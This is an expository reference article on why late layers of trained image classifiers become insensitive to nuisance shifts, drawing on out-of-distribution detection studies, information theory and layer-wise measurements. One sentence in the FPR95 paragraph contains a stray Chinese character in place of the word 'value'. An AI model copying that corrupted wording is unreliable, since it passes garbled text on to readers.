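# Why late layers of trained classifiers become insensitive to nuisance shift: invariance, information bottlenecks and neural collapse

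## What it means for a layer to miss a change in the input

A deep classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes by passing each one through a long series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called its features, from the previous layer's list. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the layers turn a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each into a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each. Finally, a linear classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying the features of the penultimate layer by weights and adding up the results, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Training adjusts the weights of all the layers together until the answers agree with human labels on a large collection of examples.

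Late layers of trained classifiers often respond weakly when the lighting, noise, style or camera changes but the object stays the same. Researchers have offered three explanations. One is that each layer adds a little invariance, which accumulates with depth. Another is that training compresses away information that isn't needed to predict the label. The most recent is neural collapse, a state late in training in which the features of each class gather at their mean.

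A layer that responds weakly to nuisance shift helps the classifier recognise a dog in bad weather, but its features are less useful for detecting a failing camera. "Responds weakly" can describe at least three different conditions, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

### Nuisance shift and semantic shift

Three photographs show a dog on a clear day, the same dog in fog, and an animal of a species absent from the training data. The right label for the foggy picture is still "dog", but none of the available labels is right for the unknown animal.

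Fog is a nuisance here, which Achille and Soatto (2017) define in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* as any variable that affects the input but is statistically independent of the label. They also prove that the input can always be written as a function of its label and some such variable, so "nuisance" can cover everything in a photograph that the label leaves open. But if most of the dogs in a collection stand in snow and most of the cats lie on sofas, snow carries information about the label and is therefore not a nuisance by this definition.

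A nuisance shift changes the distribution of nuisances but not the correct labels. It is a form of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule that connects them to labels does not (*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). In a semantic shift, classes appear that were absent from training. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes an image as x = f(s, c) and its label as y = g(s), where s is the semantic content and c is everything else. Fog in a picture of a dog changes c but not s. A picture of an animal absent from training has a new s, though its c may be ordinary. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes and gives a practical example of each. A system that encounters a bicycle for the first time faces a semantic shift, and one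 that is switched on at night faces a nuisance shift.

The border between s and c depends on the set of labels. Long and colleagues note that "beach" and "snow" are classes in ImageNet-21K but only backgrounds in other image collections. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) separates changes of style, such as photograph to sketch, from changes in sensing conditions, such as lighting, camera or sensor damage. Its formal definition of covariate shift is narrower than its examples, because it requires that the coarse structure of the images keep its distribution and that only the fine detail, given that structure, change. Thick fog flattens contrast across the whole picture, so it would probably not count as a pure covariate shift under that definition, though it does under the one used here.

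Most of the measurements come from research on out-of-distribution detection, which aims to flag inputs unlike the training data. The literature agrees that detectors should flag semantic shift, but *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) found no consensus on covariate shift, such as fog in a picture of a dog. Benchmarks either left such pictures out or counted them as out-of-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark, instead includes a "full-spectrum" setting in which a blurry dog is still a dog and the detector should accept it. Whether a weak response to fog counts as a failure therefore depends on the benchmark.

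### Information, and what a decoder can extract

Mutual information measures how much observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before observing X, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of a set of photographs show fog, the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen one does is one bit. The mutual information between a photograph's features and the presence of fog is then one bit if the features determine whether there is fog, and zero if they always leave the odds at fifty-fifty. Achille and Soatto call a representation z invariant to a nuisance n when I(z; n) = 0.

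Depth puts a limit on this quantity. If each layer computes its features only from those of the previous layer, the data processing inequality applies:

I(later layer; n) ≤ I(earlier layer; n) ≤ I(input; n)

No later layer can recover information about the fog that an earlier layer has discarded. Achille and Soatto note that in networks like ResNet, where skip connections carry a layer's input around it and add it to the output, single layers need not form a chain, but blocks of layers still do. The inequality only limits how much information a later layer can hold, so information may be lost at every step but doesn't have to be.

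A layer cannot add information about the label either, even though deep layers are better than pixels for telling dogs from cats. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) measures this difference with probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, trained on the features of one layer while the network stays frozen. In a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a linear probe misclassified 99 per cent of validation images from the raw input, 94 per cent after the first block, 77 per cent after the eighth and 31 per cent after the sixteenth and last. The error fell because the later layers made the information about the label easier for a linear classifier to use.

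Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Fix a family V of decoders, for instance all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average log-loss (the usual penalty for putting low probability on the right answer) that any member of V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest loss without X. The usable information is the difference:

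I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible decoder, but it can be far smaller if V is restricted. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message that contains all the information about the enemy's plans but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it raises the usable information from almost zero. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a feature makes existing information more usable without creating any.

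Researchers can train a probe to detect fog as well as dogs if they have pictures labelled for fog. If the probe detects fog in new pictures, the layer contains that information. Failure shows only that the probe's family of decoders cannot extract it. Researchers still rely on probes because mutual information is hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions, whereas Xu and colleagues prove that a moderate sample is enough to estimate usable information when the family V is simple enough.

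Another reason for caution with the Shannon quantity is that training cannot lower it in some networks. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that in a network that has no randomness and uses strictly increasing activation functions such as the sigmoid, the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones. This is an obstacle to claiming that a trained network keeps a minimal sufficient representation, one that holds the input's information about the label and as little else as possible.

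### Distance from the training data

A detector for unusual inputs usually measures how far a new input's features lie from those of the training set, most often using one of two distances. It rarely has a decoder trained to recognize a specific change such as fog, because nobody knows in advance what will go wrong.

The Mahalanobis distance counts standard deviations from a mean, in many dimensions at once. In the usual recipe, which Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out, one computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how training features spread around their class means. The squared distance of a new input with features z is then

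d²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, rewrite the formula as a sum of y²/λ over directions of feature space, where y is the deviation along a direction and λ is the variance of the training features along it. Because the inverse matrix divides by this variance, even a small deviation counts heavily in a direction where the training features vary little.

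Nearest-neighbour distance requires no assumption about how the data are distributed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale each penultimate feature vector to length one and measure its distance to the k-th closest training vector. They use k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

Two scores summarise how well a distance separates shifted inputs from ordinary ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen shifted input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, note that guessing gives 50 per cent, a perfect detector gives 100, and the value is the same whichever group is called "positive". FPR95 is the error rate on one group when the threshold is set so that the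 detector classifies 95 per cent of the other group correctly. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 per cent of ordinary inputs pass, and count the shifted inputs that also pass, whereas Zhang and colleagues set it so that the detector flags 95 per cent of shifted inputs, and count the false alarms. FPR95 figures from the two conventions are not comparable, because the值 depends on which group sets the threshold. For a layer that does not respond to fog, AUROC is 50 per cent and FPR95 is 95 per cent under either convention.

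Whether a layer seems to miss a change can depend on the distance used to test it. Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances on images from other datasets. They reported FPR95, the percentage of these images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. For photographs of house numbers, it was 9 per cent with the Mahalanobis distance and 28 per cent with the nearest-neighbour distance. For photographs of places, it was 84 per cent with the Mahalanobis distance and 48 per cent with the nearest-neighbour distance.

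The Mahalanobis distance can be misleading partly because it assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, which real features often violate. Müller and Hein compared two strong ImageNet classifiers on images from classes absent from the training data. The detector's error rate was 31.3 per cent with one and 58.2 per cent with the other, and they traced the higher rate to feature vectors whose lengths varied far more than the method assumes. In that network, inputs with short feature vectors were scored as close to the training data regardless of their content. Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce such vectors. Fog and darkness also reduce variation within an image, so some of a layer's apparent insensitivity to them may come from the distance measure. Scaling the features to unit length first, as Müller and Hein propose, removes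 much of the problem.

### Three senses of insensitivity

The three conditions behind the loose phrase can now have names.

- **Loss of information:** the features carry no mutual information about the nuisance.
- **Loss of decodability:** a simple readout, usually linear, cannot recover the nuisance from the features.
- **Loss of distance:** a shifted input lands no farther from the training features than an ordinary input does.

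A layer that loses all information about the fog also misses it in the other two senses. If the features are independent of the fog, they have the same distribution over foggy pictures as over clear ones. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is then zero for every family of decoders, so no probe can work. Distances also fail, because they are computed from the features and so have the same distribution in both groups. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest form of the argument. The best possible detector uses the ratio of an input's probability density under the shifted distribution to its density under the ordinary one. For these features the ratio is 1 everywhere, so even that detector can only guess.

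The mutual information I(z; n) has to be computed over a mixture of pictures that includes the shifted ones. If every training photograph was taken in clear weather, fog does not vary within the training set, so I(z; n) is zero there no matter how strongly the layer would respond to a foggy photograph.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Imagine a layer with two features, each of which equals +1 or −1 equally often. The two always have the same sign in clear weather and opposite signs in fog. Their product identifies the weather every time, so the layer retains the full bit of information about fog. Yet a linear probe trained on an even mix of clear and foggy pictures reaches its lowest log-loss by ignoring both features and predicting fifty-fifty odds, because each feature alone is positive as often in fog as in clear weather. Fog is therefore not linearly decodable, even though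 the information is intact. Distance also still detects the change. If all the training pictures were clear, their features would sit at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and every foggy picture would be two units from the nearest of them.

Loss of distance does not imply loss of information. A layer can squeeze foggy and clear pictures so close together that the distance between them is negligible in practice, yet still map every input to its own point, so a sufficiently fine decoder could tell them apart. A more ordinary case needs no squeezing. If the training set contained many foggy pictures, a new one lies at a normal distance from them, and a linear probe may easily recover the density of the fog.

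### How far a shrunken nuisance moves the features

How much distance a layer loses when it turns a nuisance down is a matter of arithmetic. The model that follows is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let one feature respond to the density of fog with gain a, so that one extra unit of fog moves the feature by a. In training, fog varied with standard deviation s0. Everything else that moves the feature, independently of fog, has standard deviation t. The training spread of the feature is then √(a²·s0² + t²), a shift of size s moves the feature by a·s, and the standardised distance, which is the Mahalanobis distance in one dimension, is

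d = a·s / √(a²·s0² + t²)

The table gives d for a shift of s = 4.

| Gain a | Fog varied in training, with other variation (s0 = 1, t = 0.1) | Fog varied, no other variation (s0 = 1, t = 0) | Fog constant in training (s0 = 0, t = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.98 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.4 |

In the first column of distances, cutting the gain tenfold reduces the distance by less than a third, and cutting it tenfold again removes almost all that was left. The distance starts to fall steeply where a·s0 drops to the size of t. If the variation is bell-shaped, the three distances correspond to AUROCs of 99.5, 95.6 and 52.5 per cent, the last of which is close to chance.

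With no other variation, shrinking the gain reduces the shift and the training spread by the same factor, so the standardised distance stays at 4 however small the gain becomes. The distance also stays the same if a and t shrink by the same factor. For example, a gain of 0.01 with t = 0.001 again gives 3.98. This matters for neural collapse, which shrinks all the variation within a class, because uniform shrinkage would leave every standardised distance unchanged. Shrinking a direction hides a shift only when something else in the feature shrinks less.

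Real layers have many directions, so a distance computed over all of them can largely miss a shift that a linear probe detects easily. Suppose a layer has 512 independent directions, the width of the penultimate layer that Sun and colleagues used, and fog shifts the input by 3.98 standard deviations along just one of them. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary input averages 512 and typically varies by about 32, while the shift adds only 16. The distance's AUROC drops from 99.5 per cent with the single feature to roughly 63 per cent. A linear probe trained on fog would still separate the two groups almost perfectly, because it would learn to use the shifted direction.

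Measurements on trained networks fit the role that the model gives to background variation. Kamoi and Kobayashi took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and split its 512 final feature directions into the nine with the largest variance and the remaining 503. Classification accuracy was 94.1 per cent with the nine and 20.5 per cent with the other 503, where guessing gives 10. But the 503 low-variance directions were better for detecting photographs of house numbers, with an AUROC of 94.05, compared with 88.09 for the nine and 93.92 for the distance over all 512. *MaRS* (2026) describes a similar pattern in residual vectors from microscope images, where the deviation of foreign images relative to the ordinary spread was 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the others. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) shows the opposite case, in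 which the Mahalanobis distance loses sensitivity along directions where outliers have inflated the training variance. House numbers are a new kind of object as well as a new kind of picture, so Kamoi and Kobayashi's results support the mechanism but give little indication of how large the effect would be for fog alone.

If a nuisance varied in training, as brightness does in a large collection of web photographs, the distance cannot exceed s/s0, here 4, however strongly the layer responds. The right-hand column of the table covers a nuisance that never varied, such as the scanner in a hospital that owns only one. The distance is then a·s/t, which has no upper limit. Even if a layer's response to the scanner has fallen tenfold, from a gain of 1 to 0.1, images from a new machine would still lie four standard deviations from the old ones.

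## How strongly each layer responds to nuisance shift

Late layers respond less than middle layers to many nuisance shifts, but they are not completely insensitive, and the earliest layer is not always the most sensitive. Most of the evidence comes from variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts to ImageNet's validation photographs, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs collected to match the originals, and GenImage contains pictures of the same classes made by image generators.

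### A peak in the middle of a vision transformer

The most direct comparison of layers is in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026), which studies ViT-B/16. This vision transformer cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a vector and updates the vectors in twelve successive blocks. An extra vector summarises the whole image, and the classifier uses it at the end. The network was pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The paper does not give the training recipe, so it is unclear which nuisances were present in training.

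Three clustering scores measured how cleanly the summary vectors of 10,000 ImageNet validation images separated from those of 10,000 shifted images at each block. The silhouette score compares an image's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. The Davies–Bouldin index divides the spread of the groups by the distance between their centres, and the Calinski–Harabasz index divides the variance between groups by the variance within them. On all three scores, the groups separated best at roughly blocks 3 to 7 and less well at earlier and later blocks. At most blocks, images of new classes stood out more than images with nuisance shifts.

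Gabetni and colleagues suggest that early blocks capture textures and colours that many image collections share, while late blocks specialise in the classes and ignore the rest, but they did not test this. The late decline could also come from greater separation between classes. All three scores fall as the spread within each group grows, and each group contains many classes, so a late block that pushes the classes apart lowers the scores even if it responds to the shift as strongly as before.

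They also measured the distance between the mean vector of ordinary images and the mean vector of shifted ones, which allows a rough check. They computed it both as a cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors) and as a straight-line distance.

| Shifted images | Cosine, block 6 | Cosine, last layer | Straight line, block 6 | Straight line, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
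| ImageNet-V2 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.079 | 0.039 |
| GenImage | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.148 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.037 | 0.344 | 0.238 | 0.245 |
| ImageNet-C, mildest | 0.071 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.156 |
| ImageNet-C, most severe | 0.074 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.217 |

The cosine distance grows at least threefold between block 6 and the last layer in every row, while the straight-line distance shrinks in every row except ImageNet-R. The last layer is therefore more sensitive than block 6 by cosine distance, but less sensitive in most rows by straight-line distance.

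The two can be reconciled. If two vectors both have length r and lie a distance D apart, their cosine distance is D²/(2r²). Solving for r gives about 0.87 at block 6 and between 0.22 and 0.30 at the last layer. Mean vectors would have these lengths if every image's vector had length one before averaging, and the vectors pointed in similar directions at block 6 but in many different directions at the last layer, where the network has sorted the images into classes. The typical distance of an image's vector from the mean would then be √(1 − r²), which for ordinary images doubles from about 0.49 at block 6 to about 0.97 at the last layer.

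Relative to that spread, the shift falls by about half for ImageNet-R and to between a quarter and a third of its earlier value for the other sets. For ImageNet-V2 it falls about fourfold, half because the mean moves less and half because the images spread out more. If the assumption about length is right, the rival explanation accounts for a good part of the late decline but not all of it.

From the mildest to the most severe corruption, the straight-line distance in the table grows by 1 per cent at block 6 and by 39 per cent at the last layer. Block 6 responds to whether a picture comes from ImageNet-C, but hardly to how badly it is damaged. File compression may be part of the reason. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, point out that the standard ImageNet-C files are JPEG-compressed, and that the compression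 itself reportedly lowers recognition performance. A middle layer that responds to compression would respond similarly to all five severities.

### What detectors recover from late features

Gabetni and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour detector on ViT-B/16. They do not say which layer it used, though the method normally uses the penultimate one. Its AUROC was 58.3 per cent on ImageNet-V2, 86.0 on ImageNet-R, 75.0 on ImageNet-C and 59.5 on GenImage. At the threshold that caught 95 per cent of the ImageNet-V2 pictures, it also wrongly flagged 93 per cent of ordinary ones.

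The low score on ImageNet-V2 is weak evidence of insensitivity, because there may be little shift to detect. Schneider and colleagues found no systematic covariate shift in that set that their method could correct. Still, the two sets must differ in some regular way, because a classifier that Gabetni and colleagues trained on labelled examples used block-6 features to tell them apart with an AUROC of 97.1 per cent.

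Training a detector helps a lot at late blocks too. Gabetni and colleagues compared five detectors, each a small network with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 ordinary images and an unlabelled pool of 14,000, half of them shifted. All five did worse with features from block 11 than with features from block 6, by between 1 and 10 percentage points of AUROC, but the best fell only from 98.2 to 97.0 per cent, averaged over the four shifted sets. The nearest-neighbour detector averaged 69.7 per cent on the same sets. Its task was harder because it was given no shifted images in advance, but the gap suggests that late layers shrink the distance between ordinary and shifted images much more than they reduce a detector's ability to tell them apart, at least when the detector can be nonlinear.

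In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at a network's last layers. They trained a small network of three convolutional and four dense layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and another on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). They then shifted the images with noise, blur and geometric changes such as rotation and zoom. For each of the last three dense layers, they multiplied every incoming feature by each of its outgoing weights and measured how far the resulting table was from each class's average table.

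This is less exotic than it sounds. If w_ij is the weight from feature i to output j, and m_i is the class average of feature x_i, the squared distance is

Σ_i (Σ_j w_ij²)(x_i − m_i)²

This measure is therefore a weighted squared distance, in which a feature counts for more if the next layer gives it large weights. A response in features that the classifier barely uses would add little to it.

Arnal and colleagues then applied a statistical test to samples of ordinary and shifted images and measured its power, the percentage of trials in which it detected the shift. Averaged over shifts and sample sizes, power on MNIST was 56.4 per cent at the third-last dense layer, 53.0 at the second-last and 51.9 at the last. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 53.7, 47.6 and 44.9. The decline is steady but modest, and all three layers are near the end of the network.

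On MNIST, the larger drop in power came between the last layer's features and the network's class confidences, where power was 25.1 per cent. The difference was clearest for blur: with samples of 100 images, half of them blurred at the highest strength, the test detected the shift in 92 per cent of trials using the last dense layer and in 5 per cent using the confidences. On Fashion-MNIST, though, power was slightly higher with the confidences, at 46.2 per cent, than with the last layer, so the final step does not always make a shift harder to detect.

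### Large shifts in the first and last layers

Schneider and colleagues obtained a result that does not fit a simple story of late insensitivity. Their network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which contains batch normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts from each feature its training mean μ_s and divides by its training standard deviation σ_s. Schneider and colleagues estimated the corresponding statistics μ_t and σ_t for corrupted images, separately for each of the 95 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C. One of their three measures of the difference is, for a single feature,

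(μ_t − μ_s)²/σ_s² + (σ_t/σ_s − 1)²

The first term is the squared standardised distance between the means, and the second measures the change in spread. On all three measures, the shift appeared mainly in the first and final layers. It was largest in the layers that reduce the resolution of the feature grid.

Schneider and colleagues updated the statistics stage by stage, so each later stage received features that the earlier stages had already renormalised. The late shift was therefore not simply left over from the early one. They conclude that the first layers can correct superficial changes such as brightness and contrast, while other changes can be corrected only in later layers. The measurements are consistent with this conclusion but do not rule out other explanations.

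Each pair of statistics comes from 50,000 images, and averaging over so many can reveal a shift that is small compared with the variation between images. Such a shift may be hard to detect in a single image. If corruption moves a normally distributed feature by half a standard deviation, the change in the mean is clear, but the feature alone separates corrupted from clean images with an AUROC of only 64 per cent. The measures also add up contributions from all the features in a layer. A ResNet-50 has 64 features in its first layer and up to 2,048 in its last group of blocks, so width alone could raise the values for late layers.

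When Schneider and colleagues replaced the means and variances from training with those of the corrupted images, the network's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent. The features it needed had evidently survived the corruption, but with the wrong mean and variance. The benefit depended on the training data. For one larger network trained on ImageNet alone, the replacement cut the benchmark's error score from 66.6 to 56.7. With prior training on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the score barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6. Schneider and colleagues infer that very large and varied training sets can remove the shift in means and variances, although the lack of improvement is indirect evidence for this.

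The pattern differs again in a smaller network. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* takes a ResNet-18 trained on some of the CIFAR-10 classes and records each image's largest activation at the end of each of the four stages. By this measure, photographs of house numbers differed from ordinary test images in the early stages but became more similar to them in later ones. Images of CIFAR-10 classes absent from training looked ordinary in the early stages and stood out only later.

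We would expect this pattern if depth removes nuisances and brings out classes, but the evidence is weak. House numbers differ from the training images in object type as well as in nuisances, and a single maximum discards nearly everything else in a layer. Sun and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which uses all the penultimate features, on another CIFAR-10 network and found that it still flagged most house numbers.

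### Which layers need retraining

In *Self-Supervised Dynamic Networks for Covariate Shift Robustness*, Cohen, Shulman and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10, then retrained one block at a time on corrupted versions of the images, keeping the others fixed. They compared each retrained block with the original using centred kernel alignment, an index that is high when two sets of features arrange the same images in a similar way. As a control, they computed the index between networks trained from different random starting points. After retraining, similarity fell furthest below the control in the early layers, and this was broadly true for all the corruptions.

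The index measures how much a block changes when retrained to handle corruption, not how much its features change on corrupted images. A late block might change little either because the shift hardly reaches it or because retraining it cannot undo damage from earlier layers.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy after such partial retraining and found that the best block to retrain depends on what has changed. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, retraining only the first block of a ResNet-26 beat retraining the whole network by almost 3 percentage points on average. Retraining a middle block of a ResNet-50 worked best when the subclasses changed, so that "vegetables" meant different vegetables from those in training. Retraining the last layer worked best when a misleading link between gender and hair colour disappeared.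 Of these changes, only corruption is a nuisance shift in the sense used here, because the subclass and the misleading cue both carried information about the label.

Natural shifts gave a similar split. Lee and colleagues adapted CLIP, a vision transformer pretrained on captioned images, to tissue slides from one set of hospitals and to satellite images. They then retrained parts of it on a small amount of data from new hospitals or from new regions and years. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

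| Part retrained | Slides from new hospitals | Satellite images from new regions and years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Whole network | 92.3 | 38.9 |

The first layer suits the hospital case, perhaps because lighting differs between hospitals, and the late blocks suit the regional case, perhaps because buildings differ in shape and spacing between regions.

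Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the advantage of early layers. In a two-layer network, retraining the first layer can fully correct some input changes that retraining the last layer cannot. Retraining the first layer can work well even when the features of every later layer have shifted, because correcting its output also returns the later features to normal. So a large benefit from early retraining is compatible with the late shifts that Schneider and colleagues measured.

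### Measure, shift and architecture

The two ImageNet studies probably conflict mostly because they use different measures. Gabetni and colleagues' clustering scores compare single images, so differences between classes act as noise, whereas Schneider and colleagues averaged those differences out. A small, uniform displacement of late features would therefore affect Schneider and colleagues' measure much more than the clustering scores. Architecture is a less likely cause, because Gabetni and colleagues ran similar comparisons on a ResNet-50 and again chose a group of blocks in the middle, the second of four.

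The size of the shift limits how strongly any layer can respond to it. Gabetni and colleagues also tested a simple nearest-neighbour baseline on block-6 features. It scored 51.5 per cent on ImageNet-V2 and 57.3 on GenImage, below the 58.3 and 59.5 of the nearest-neighbour detector already described. Both sets are hard to detect by distance even in the middle of the network, so that detector's poor results on them cannot be attributed to late layers.

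For stronger shifts, a layer's response depends on the kind of change. The block-6 baseline reached 87.0 per cent on ImageNet-C but only 62.6 on ImageNet-R, while the other detector did better on ImageNet-R (86.0) than on ImageNet-C (75.0). The two methods differ in more than the layer they use, but the straight-line distances between means show the same pattern. Corrupted photographs move the mean further than artistic renditions do at block 6, and less far at the last layer. Late layers may respond more to sketches than to noise because a sketch changes the shapes and surfaces the network uses to recognise an object.

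Architecture seems to matter at the output. A common detector uses only the highest class score before the network converts its scores to probabilities. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports that this detector had an AUROC of 86.7 per cent on ImageNet-R and 67.9 per cent on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50. Gabetni and colleagues obtained 74.8 and 74.9 per cent with ViT-B/16. The two networks may also have been trained differently, which could explain the difference in results.

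## Invariance that builds up from layer to layer

On the first explanation, late layers become insensitive through many small reductions. If every layer cut the response to a nuisance by a fifth relative to the response to the object, this relative response would fall to 11 per cent of its original size after ten layers. This requires operations that shrink the response to a nuisance more than the response to the object. Convolutional networks have several, each acting on a different nuisance.

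### What each operation cancels

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount, the output changes by that amount times the sum of the weights, so if the weights sum to zero, the output stays the same. The table applies three filters to a row of three pixels. Its last row uses a simple model of fog that mixes each pixel half and half with a grey of 200.

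| Row of pixels | Weights −1, 0, 1 | Weights −1, 0, 1.1 | Weights ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 50, 60, 80 | 30 | 38 | 63.3 |
| Brighter by 20: 70, 80, 100 | 30 | 40 | 83.3 |
| Twice the light: 100, 120, 160 | 60 | 76 | 126.7 |
| Uniform fog: 125, 130, 140 | 15 | 29 | 131.7 |

The first filter ignores added brightness completely, and the second, whose weights sum to 0.1, passes on a tenth of it. Training tends to produce such filters. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, examined the first layer of VGG-16, a network with thirteen convolutional and three fully connected layers. They found that average filter weights were near zero after training but not before, when the random weights in a filter of only 3 by 3 positions often share a sign. Most networks pad the edges of a picture with zeros, so even a trained filter still responds to added brightness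 where it overlaps the padding.

Doubling the light doubles the first filter's output, and uniform fog halves it, so contrast survives this step. Normalisation can remove it, but only if the network computes the mean and spread from the picture itself. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) subtract the mean μ of all the features in a layer and divide by their standard deviation σ, separately for each input. If the input grows by a factor δ, then each summed input a, the mean and the standard deviation all grow by δ, and the factor cancels:

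(δa − δμ) / (δσ) = (a − μ) / σ

Layer normalisation turns filter outputs of 30, 10 and −10 into 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and it gives the same result for 60, 20 and −20. Zero-sum filters followed by this step would therefore cancel uniform fog completely. Real fog thickens with distance, so it would not cancel completely. Vision transformers also use layer normalisation, but they first add a vector that encodes each square's position, so the cancellation is inexact.

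Batch normalisation does not have this property in normal use, because its mean and spread stay fixed after training. With a stored mean of 10 and a stored standard deviation of 20, an output of 30 becomes 1 and an output of 60 becomes 2.5. A third variant, instance normalisation, uses the mean and spread of each feature across the positions of a single picture. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) tested what this removes. Instance normalisation's advantage over batch normalisation persisted when all training pictures had the same contrast but shrank greatly when they had roughly the same style, so it seems to cancel more than contrast.

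*Two at Once* (2018) adds instance normalisation only to the early part of a network. It found that in networks with batch normalisation, differences in appearance changed the features mainly in the shallower half. According to the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), instance normalisation in deeper layers is harmful because it removes content those layers need.

Rectification sets negative outputs to zero, so −30 and −60 become indistinguishable. But if the layer also contains the mirror-image filter, with weights 1, 0, −1, that filter outputs 30 and 60 in the same two cases. The two filters can also still distinguish a dark-to-light edge from a light-to-dark one. The sign is lost only when a later layer adds their outputs.

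Pooling replaces the outputs at neighbouring positions with their average or maximum. If one of four positions contains a 30 and the others contain zeros, the maximum is 30 wherever the edge lies within the window. Striding computes outputs only at, say, every second position, which coarsens the grid. If the outputs aren't averaged first, though, a one-pixel shift can change which values striding keeps.

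### Scattering and pooling over transformations

Two mathematical theories explain how such operations can produce invariance without destroying the information needed to recognise an object. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, built a network whose filters are fixed rather than learned. They are wavelets, short wave patterns of many sizes and orientations that average to zero. Each layer convolves its input with the wavelets and takes the absolute value, and the network then averages the results over a window of width 2^J. Without the absolute value, averaging over the whole picture would always give zero, because the wavelets themselves average to zero.

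Let τ(x) be the distance by which a smooth deformation moves the point x, and let f_τ be the deformed image. If the deformation is mild enough (its gradient nowhere exceeds ½), the scattering representation S satisfies

‖S(f_τ) − S(f)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖f‖ · (2^(−J)·|τ| + L·|∇τ| + |Hτ|)

Here |τ| is the largest displacement, |∇τ| the strongest local stretching and |Hτ| the strongest bending. C is a constant, L is a logarithmic factor of at least 1, and m is the number of layers, counting the plain average of the image as the first. A pure shift involves no stretching or bending, so only the first term remains, and it halves each time the window doubles. The Fourier spectrum (the strength of each frequency in the image) is also unaffected by shifts, but it is not stable under stretching. Enlarging an image by 1 per cent moves each frequency by 1 per cent of its value, so the high frequencies that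 represent fine detail move a long way.

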